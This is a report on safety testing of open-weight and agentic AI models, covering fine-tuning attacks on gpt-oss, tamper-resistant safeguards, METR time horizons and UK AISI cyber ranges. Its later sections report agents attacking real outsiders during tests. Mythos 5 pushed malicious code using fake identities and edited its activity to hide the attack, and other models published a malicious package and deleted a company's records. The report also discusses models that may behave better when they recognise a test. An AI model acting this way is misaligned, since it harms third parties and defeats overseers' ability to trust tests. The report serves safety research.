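OpenAI carried out a test of this kind before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat.

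Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They played this attacker themselves, using OpenAI's most effective training methods. They first made a version that refused almost nothing and answered general science questions about as well as before. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from the threshold and fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

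OpenAI compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of its own closed model o3. It had already judged o3 to be below High, so if the most dangerous version of gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it was presumably below High too. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the model.

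| Biology test | What it covers | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below o3 and human experts, slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a threat | Below o3, too close to the three open-weight models to separate |
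| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing failures in unpublished protocols | Below o3, clearly above the open-weight models |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | Knowledge of pathogens, virology and molecular biology | Similar to o3 on average, 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |

The extra training improved the model's hacking much less. On professional-level problems from hacking competitions, the fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error and both scored below o3. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Other ways of raising the score added no more than four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional problem to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching a downloaded program for flaws could make that many attempts, but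 so many failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

The model failed because it mismanaged its time, made mistakes with its tools and dropped promising approaches too early. These reasons are more useful than the scores because they are weaknesses of agents in general, and training on hacking did little to fix them. Developers who improve general-purpose agents will therefore also make them better at hacking, whether they intend to or not. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed an entire simulated network attack without any special training by the testers.

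OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either subject, even after this training. On most of the biology tests, an existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights might add a small amount of biological capability to what was freely available, and OpenAI published them.

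### Weaknesses of the study

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might do better than they did. Their training data were limited and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and their scaffolds were basic. They also did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, as an attacker might try to do.

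Another weakness is that the researchers did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models. They compared a worst-case, fine-tuned version of gpt-oss with ordinary versions of the others, which made gpt-oss look worse than it was. The true difference was probably smaller. When deciding whether to release a model, overstating this difference is safer than understating it.

A more serious problem is that OpenAI used the same High threshold that it applies to models on its own servers, without the earlier triggers that Tse and colleagues recommend for open weights. A model slightly weaker than o3 may be less safe than o3 once its weights are public. OpenAI partly allowed for this by giving more weight than usual to the comparison with other open-weight models, but that comparison measures marginal risk against a moving baseline.

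OpenAI also consulted METR (2025), an outside organisation that evaluates advanced models, which reviewed the method for the two subjects, starting from an early draft of the study. METR did not attempt to assess the model's overall abilities or say whether OpenAI should release the weights, so OpenAI made that judgement itself.

### What other developers have done

The study has faults, but few others like it have followed. When Casper and colleagues published their survey of the field in March 2026, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported this kind of test before release.

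Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a wider review for the research organisation RAND. They argue that developers have largely borrowed their tests from closed models and so miss the risks particular to open weights. They proposed four practices, which they call proportional evaluation, and checked 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 against them. One family met all four, and most met none. Developers may have run tests they never published, but users and governments cannot take those into account, so the finding is damaging even if they did. Stephen Casper co-wrote both papers, so they are less independent than they look, though anyone can check their claims against developers' public reports.

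One reason for the shortage is that no standard procedure exists. Casper and colleagues explain that results depend heavily on the settings testers choose, and that a model may withstand one kind of modification but fail under another. Researchers also measure the attacker's effort in different units, such as training steps, amount of text or computing power. A developer can therefore choose a form of attack that its model happens to withstand and advertise the result. Another reason for the shortage is that retraining a very large model even once takes a lot of hardware, and testers need to try many variations.

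Zhipu became somewhat more cautious with its releases in 2026. It published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, its June model, The Next Web reports. For GLM-5.3, besides delaying the weights, it published scores on two hacking benchmarks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The framework that Zhipu wrote with Concordia AI in November goes further. It describes tests under hostile fine-tuning as necessary before any release of frontier weights, and calls for new tests whenever the training data, training methods, tools or form of release change significantly.

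### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in testing can withhold the model or try to build one in which the ability is missing or hard to restore. The most promising way to build such a model is to filter hazardous material out of the data before training. The model then never acquires the hazardous knowledge, whereas refusal training only teaches a model not to use what it knows.

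Tse and colleagues describe filtering training data as one of the most durable defences. They cite studies in which filtered models resisted hostile fine-tuning far better than models that developers had patched after training, without doing worse on unrelated tasks. In one of these studies, by Kyle O'Brien, Casper and others, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Casper and colleagues report that filtered models have withstood thousands of steps of hostile training, where each step adjusts the weights once.

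OpenAI had less success. It roughly halved the amount of biological material in several of the datasets used for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. The datasets were so large that the remaining half may have been enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues take the result as a sign that the details of the filtering matter, and complain that developers seldom publish enough detail for outsiders to compare methods. Wallace and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that restoring the missing material might not help an attacker much either.

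Filtering also seems to work when developers remove material on a whole field of science, but to work poorly for narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as offensive language. Hacking is especially difficult because repairing a flaw requires understanding how someone could exploit it, so a model that knew nothing about attacks would probably be bad at defence too. Casper and colleagues count this as an unsolved problem. It matters because open-weight models have advanced most alarmingly in hacking.

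A model can also use information it hasn't memorized. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant paper or textbook. An agent that can search the web might find such a text itself. A model without this training might be worse at finding and interpreting specialist sources, as human beginners are compared with experts, but Casper and colleagues knew of no one who had tested this in large models.

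A developer may also discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter let too much through, and then have to choose between starting again and publishing a model it knows is flawed.

### Training a model to resist modification

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards harder to remove from a finished model. Some methods are designed to suppress dangerous knowledge ("unlearning"), and others simulate hostile fine-tuning during training to prepare the model for it.

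Researchers who propose a defence against tampering often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other teams attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred steps, and that ordinary safety training fails within dozens. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Tse and colleagues add that unlearning has often hidden knowledge without removing it, and that as few as ten training examples have been enough to bring it back. Data filtering has a better record, but this also calls for some caution, because O'Brien and Casper helped write both the filtering study and the survey that praises it.

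Training steps are also a poor measure of protection. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defence that made the attack ten times as expensive would still leave the price in the hundreds of dollars, which might discourage a casual attacker but would make no difference to the attacker in OpenAI's study. Obtaining the right training data could be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing, but nobody has established how big an obstacle it is.

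Developers had not adopted even these imperfect defences by late 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) found no tamper-resistant safeguards in Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemma models or xAI's Grok 1.

Researchers are also trying to teach models false information about dangerous procedures, so that a person who strips out a model's refusals gets wrong answers. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes one such decoy defence and an experiment on eight open-weight models, with most of the rules fixed before the measurements. The researchers first checked that each undefended model gave accurate enough answers after an attack, because otherwise false answers from a defended model would not show that the defence worked. The largest model had 122 billion parameters, less than a twentieth as many as Kimi K3. Decoys might fool a novice more easily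 than an expert, who can check the answers. Casper and colleagues warn that changing one of a model's beliefs can also disturb related ones, so an honest chemist might receive false answers too.

Developers could also confine dangerous abilities to separate parts of the model during training and leave those parts out of the published files. This would suit hacking or virology well, because the developer could keep the full model for vetted users and publish a version without those abilities. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have so far shown this only at small scale.

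### Tests of ability and tests of refusal

If anyone can remove a model's safeguards for the price of a meal, its refusal rate doesn't show what a criminal can do with a modified copy. Tests of ability are still useful, because a developer can run them with the safeguards already removed.

| Test | What it can show | Does the result hold after someone modifies the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of plain requests | What careless or unskilled users will get | No |
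| Refusal of prompts written to defeat safeguards | What users can get without changing the weights | No |
| Effort needed to remove safeguards | Who could make an unsafe copy | Only until somebody shares one |
| Ability without refusals | What people can do with an unsafe copy | Yes, as a minimum |
| Ability after worst-case fine-tuning | What a well-resourced attacker could achieve | Yes, until methods improve |

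SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark.

This is compatible with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 resisted bypass prompts relatively well. A model may firmly refuse requests that its developer trained it to refuse, and still treat writing exploits as ordinary technical work.

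Refusals interfered with measuring Opus 4.7's ability, and an outside tester needs Anthropic's help to get past them. Anyone can measure an open-weight model's ability directly, as the security company Irregular did with GLM-5.2. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model completed none of the attacks that required several linked stages, although it often got through the first of these stages. Irregular's overall estimate of the model's hacking ability was close to CAISI's. These results are a better guide to the danger from a modified copy than any count of refusals, although fine-tuning might increase the model's ability.

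Refusal tests are still useful because most people who use an open-weight model never try to remove its safeguards. A shop that builds a customer assistant on such a model, for example, needs to know whether it will give a distressed customer dangerous advice. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that Nvidia launched Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for such companies, on 1 December 2026. Nvidia developed it with Microsoft and other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group. It combines a shared list of risks, tests for them, and further training aimed at the weaknesses the tests reveal. Developers can then repeat the tests to see whether the training helped.

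The list of risks, which Nvidia and Microsoft wrote for business users, also feeds into the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, a ranking of open and closed models. The index includes legitimate requests as well as harmful ones. The legitimate requests matter because a model could get a perfect score on the harmful ones by refusing everything, and no company would want to use it. But the index measures how models respond to requests, so a good score is no evidence about what an attacker could make from the weights. Fine-tuning can also undo the improvements that developers make with the tools. A buyer or an official may see a high place in a "safety" ranking and wrongly assume that it also covers modified versions of the model.

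Tests of ability are useful even when they come too late to stop a release, because they can show defenders what to change. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported an experiment with security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's makers can respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Teaching GLM-5.3 to refuse would not protect Firefox's users, because the model's weights are already public.

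## Testing what agents can do and how they behave

Epoch AI asked GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks and found that it could. Such a test measures an agent's ability. It does not show what an agent does when an attack is the quickest way to finish its job but nobody has asked for one. It also does not guarantee that the attacks stay inside the test.

Evaluators test agents for capability, propensity and containment. If a shop were testing a refund agent, capability would be whether the agent can settle a disputed claim from start to finish, propensity would be whether it ever breaks the refund policy to close a case, and containment would be whether the test keeps its payments from reaching real bank accounts. UK AISI designed a hacking exercise in July 2026 to measure capability, but the exercise also produced evidence about propensity and containment.

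### What a score describes

An agent's score depends on its scaffold, tools and budget as well as its model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation accounts for this. METR staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a suitable scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the agent six times on each task in a larger set, up to a limit on tokens and time. This set is separate because tuning the scaffold on the test tasks would inflate the agent's score. Afterwards, reviewers look for runs in which the agent scored without doing the work, and check that the token budget was large enough.

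With an open-weight model, METR also has to find a host that runs it correctly. Even then, the score applies only to the setup METR tested.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, expresses an agent's ability as a length of human work. If an agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of them as quickly as they can. It then fits a curve to each agent's results. The predicted chance of success at a task that takes a person time t is

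1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. CAISI's formula for comparing models has the same shape, with an estimated difficulty in place of human working time. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR pays also come to each task with little background, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new freelancer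 than for someone who knows the project.

METR has struggled to keep its tasks hard enough. In January, METR (2026) wrote that its latest set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do, and since May it has warned that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and showed that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish work that takes a person about a week. The time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

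The growth is easier to establish than the exact values. When METR (2026) checked its statistical assumptions in March, it found that one correction might lower the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. A 60% cut would reduce a 40-hour horizon to 16 hours, a difference that agents would make up in under five months at the reported pace.

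### Objections from real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that time horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in ordinary jobs. A test that a computer can mark needs a clear task with a definite answer, and real work is often messier. Naam cites data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI, which show agents managing much shorter tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that agents completed inside OpenAI at 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

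Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a smaller but more direct test, in which Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

METR accepts much of this criticism. In its follow-up work, agents did substantially worse when they were scored on the overall quality of their work than when a program checked their answers. The critics have the better evidence on whether agents can replace office staff. Their objection matters less for hacking, where it is usually easy to check whether an attacker has gained control of a machine. Time horizons are therefore likely to be a better guide to some dangerous abilities than to most useful ones.

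### Small error rates over many steps

An agent that succeeds half the time may be reliable enough for a criminal but not for a bank. The chance of failure also grows with the length of the task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
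| 99% | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would fail nearly two-thirds of 100-step tasks. The table also helps explain why horizons can grow so quickly. Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets an agent take ten times as many steps with about the same chance of success, even if the improvement per step is too small to notice.

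Real agents don't fit this model exactly. They can notice and correct some of their mistakes, which raises the success rate. Failures also cluster in particular tasks. GPT-5 failed some tasks every time, which would not happen if its mistakes were purely random. Still, the arithmetic shows roughly how far a 50% horizon is from dependable work. If the risk of a fatal error stayed constant throughout a task, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 35 minutes.

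METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to other horizons. But a hospital or bank deciding whether to let an agent work alone needs the actual value, and has to test its own agent to find it.

### UK AISI's hardest cyber range

Attackers can tolerate failure, so an agent that could get through a well-protected network even occasionally would be worrying. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models had got through its hardest cyber range in every run they completed.

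The range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike "The Last Ones", it has strong security controls and no route planted by its designers. The agent's only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, excluding one run that an infrastructure fault cut short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

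GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If testers had stopped every run at 50 million tokens, they would have recorded at least half as failures. The agents designed experiments to learn how the protected services worked and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the range's designers spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

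A mistake in the set-up made the task easier than UK AISI intended. The agents could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, though they still had no passwords. The range had automatic protection on its computers but nobody watching for intruders. UK AISI also turned off one of Windows' security features because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on.

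A separate evaluation suggests that the lack of human defenders matters a great deal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the model 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on evasion, up from 51%. If GPT-6 Astra is much better at breaking in but hardly better at hiding, testing it on a range without defenders will reveal the improvement but not the weakness. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not breach its fully hardened targets, so testers evidently differ in what they mean by "hardened".

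Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, but cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Haigh also expected open-weight models with comparable skills during 2027. UK AISI ran the test with OpenAI's safeguards switched off, so the result overstates what an ordinary customer could do with these models today, though that caveat would not apply to an open-weight model.

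### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access because of what it had learned from an exercise in July. In the July exercise, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. As was common practice, staff left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

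UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations outside the exercise, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the change. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. In another case, an agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

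The activity began on 25 July, and nobody was watching the agents as they worked. On 28 July UK AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

UK AISI accepts part of the blame. An error in some of the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But Mythos 5 also went out of bounds in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended. The set-up mistakes explain how it could reach strangers, but they are a weaker explanation for the fake identities.

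### Replaying the incident

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas" in its written reasoning, the text a model produces while working through a task. It might therefore have attacked only because it mistook a real person for part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a study for UK AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by changing the information the model had.

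During a long task, the scaffold periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary, because a model can take in only so much text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. In some runs they let the agent continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the responses of websites and tools so that nothing reached the real internet. In others they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

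With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would cause harm and was out of bounds. But when it continued the task with the same information, it attacked as often as before. Even with all 16 edits, it attacked in every observed run. After the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Correcting the misreading changed the model's answers but not its actions, so the misreading cannot be the whole explanation. A direct prohibition worked much better than evidence of harm, but no shop could list everything its refund agent must not do. Asking an agent about ethics is also a poor test of how it will behave during a task.

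Six of the seven models in UK AISI's replay often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. In Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack 83% of the time, but three other models did so only 0–13% of the time, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The starting point probably explains some of the difference between the two sets of replays, because UK AISI resumed the task when the attack was ready to launch, and a model may continue an attack that it would not have started.

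Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. Mythos 5 produced more of these invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is an unlikely cause. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, though they had too little information about the training to be sure.

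The diagnosis relies on what models write about themselves, which may not reflect what produces their actions. The gap between the models' answers and their behaviour is firmer evidence because the researchers observed both directly.

### Beyond one model

To find out how common such attacks are, the researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge had a permitted target that earlier attempts had failed to break, and an outsider whom the model could attack instead. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider and, when it did not, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

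| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
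| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 got the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into difficulties or expected to, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might well have gone through with the attack. A test of behaviour can therefore make a weak agent look safe, and its developer would discover the risk only after making the agent more capable.

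### When a model recognises a test

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also wrote much more often that they might be in a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it makes good results hard to interpret, because a model may behave well in a test for reasons that do not apply outside it.

Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, but breaks the rules in 20% of the situations it takes to be real. Testers will see it break the rules in 2% of runs. In ordinary use, where it has no reason to suspect a test, the rate could be 20%. A later version that recognised every test would never break the rules in testing, even if it behaved no better in ordinary use.

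Nobody has shown that the newer Anthropic models behave like this. Järviniemi and colleagues say only that they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from greater awareness of being tested. Counting the runs in which a model mentions being tested is not enough to separate the two, because a model may not write down everything that affects its actions. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers later asked it what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers said it was a test of its behaviour. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers.

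A model can also recognise that its surroundings are fake without concluding that anyone is testing its behaviour. It may then behave worse than it would in reality, since attacking an imaginary person harms nobody. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. The researchers therefore left the model out of the replay study.

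Still, they advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has correctly written that the setting is simulated. Mythos 5 also wrote that a real maintainer was simulated. A model that mistakes a real situation for a simulation can act there as it does in simulations.

### What a clean record proves

Like evaluation awareness, a limited number of test runs is a reason for caution about good results. Suppose an agent breaks no rules in 300 runs. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would still be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, testers can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower rates. In general, n clean runs rule out rates above about 3/n.

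At a failure rate of 1%, a shop's agent that handles 10,000 refund claims a month could fail on 100 of them. To show that the rate was below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. That many runs may be affordable for refund claims, but not for a hacking task that takes 15 hours and costs $168 per run, because the total would be about $5 million.

The calculation assumes that each run provides independent evidence. If testers run 100 scenarios three times each and the agent always does the same thing in a given scenario, they have 100 independent results and can rule out only rates of bad behaviour above 3%. If the agent recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those regardless of how it would act in real use, only 30 of the 300 runs are informative, and testers can rule out only rates above about 10%.

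The tests must also resemble the situations the agent will meet. Opus 5 attacked in 1% of UK AISI's scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. In a different simulation by Anthropic, where the challenge could not be solved within the rules, both models took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, though only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. But a developer who had seen only the lower figures would have had no reason to expect the higher ones.

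### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic built that simulation because its own models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. It disclosed three incidents in July 2026 and a fourth in September, involving four models and seven runs in total. In each case the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the outside company that built the exercises had mistakenly left the connection open. Nobody had specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

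In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the agent used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a similar name to its fictional target and deleted records. An internal research model stopped its attack after writing in its reasoning that the target was real, but it continued in most replays. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abandon its task.

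Anthropic at first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that account and acknowledged that it should not have drawn such firm conclusions from the models' statements. Mythos 5 had strong evidence that the internet was real. In replays with clearer evidence, it usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated misbehaviour this severe.

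The company was also slow to discover the incidents. Its first search covered about 141,000 records of test runs and missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January and was discovered in August. A second search, of about 481 million records, found no further cases as serious as these four.

Other developers have had similar failures. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed one, and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports another at Google. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, among the companies that have disclosed misbehaving agents.

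Cutting off internet access would have prevented the Anthropic and UK AISI incidents, but it also makes a test less realistic, since real attackers have internet access. UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also building controls that allow only limited connections, and monitoring that can block an agent as it works. Someone who tests a downloaded model at home has no security team to notice strange traffic and no provider's filters, so isolating the test machine may be the only thing that protects outsiders.

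### How few developers publish tests

All this evidence comes from a few companies and institutes that chose to publish it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what the developers of 30 widely used agents had made public by the end of 2025. It covered 45 pieces of information about each agent, such as its tools, approval steps and safety tests, for a total of 1,350 entries. It found no information for 227 entries (17%). For entries on safety, it found none for 135 of 240 (56%). Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 30 agents.

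The index measures what developers publish, so some may have run tests they kept private. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies responded with substantive comments. The index also leaves out tests of the underlying model, and nearly all the agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, whose developers publish safety tests. But those tests do not cover another company's scaffold and tools, so a shop that buys one of these agents would usually have to test for itself whether the agent follows the shop's refund policy.

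## Supervising agents in use

However well a shop tests its refund agent, some mistakes will appear only when the agent handles real claims. Putting an employee in charge of the agent achieves little unless that employee can prevent, stop or reverse those mistakes in time.

### Approving, interrupting and undoing

People can oversee a working agent by approving its actions beforehand, watching it and interrupting, or reviewing what it did and undoing mistakes. Each method works well for some tasks and badly for others.

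Suppose a shop's agent is about to send £4,000 to a supplier's new bank account by a transfer that the bank can't recall. An approver can prevent a loss if they see the right facts, such as that the account details changed yesterday. Someone watching the screen has a few seconds to react, while someone who reviews the payments next morning will find the mistake too late to get the money back. If the shop holds every payment to a new account for a day, a reviewer can still cancel it. Keeping deleted files for a month similarly lets reviewers reverse a deletion.

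Other agents act faster than anyone can read. Approving every line of Claude's rewrite of Bun would have slowed it to reading speed. Review suits this kind of work better, because the new code can stay in a separate copy until engineers have run tests and read a sample. An agent that acts quickly on live systems needs an automatic stop, such as a rule that pauses the refund agent after 50 refunds in an hour. The employee then supervises mainly by choosing the limit and deciding when the agent may restart.

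Delegation between agents is harder to supervise because an employee may see only the first agent's request. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank with one agent on its advisory side and another on its trading side, separated by a barrier meant to keep news of pending deals from traders. The advisory agent reads about a deal and gives the trading agent a task. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but together they may breach the barrier. A manager who approved either step alone would see nothing wrong. Interrupting the first agent won't stop the second unless the software relays the command, and nobody can undo the damage without a record of what both agents did.

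### The arithmetic of attention

Approval also takes time. If a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person spends one minute reviewing each, the daily review takes 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. If only 1% of the actions can't be undone, reviewing just those takes 100 minutes.

The time saved depends on picking out the right 1%. Suppose a filter catches 95 of the 100 irreversible actions and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900. The employee now has 293 requests to review, which takes nearly five hours, and two-thirds of that time goes to false alarms. Five irreversible actions a day still go through without review. The filter also has to judge actions in context. Saving a customer list to the shop's own server is easy to reverse, but saving it to a public website may not be, since someone could copy it within minutes.

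The 1% in this example is close to the result of the only large measurement available. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (February 2026), Anthropic examined the actions of agents that its customers had built on Claude, and about 0.8% appeared irreversible. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, which is a much weaker condition than a person approving each action. Both figures are rough because Claude classified the actions, often without seeing what the customer's staff did elsewhere.

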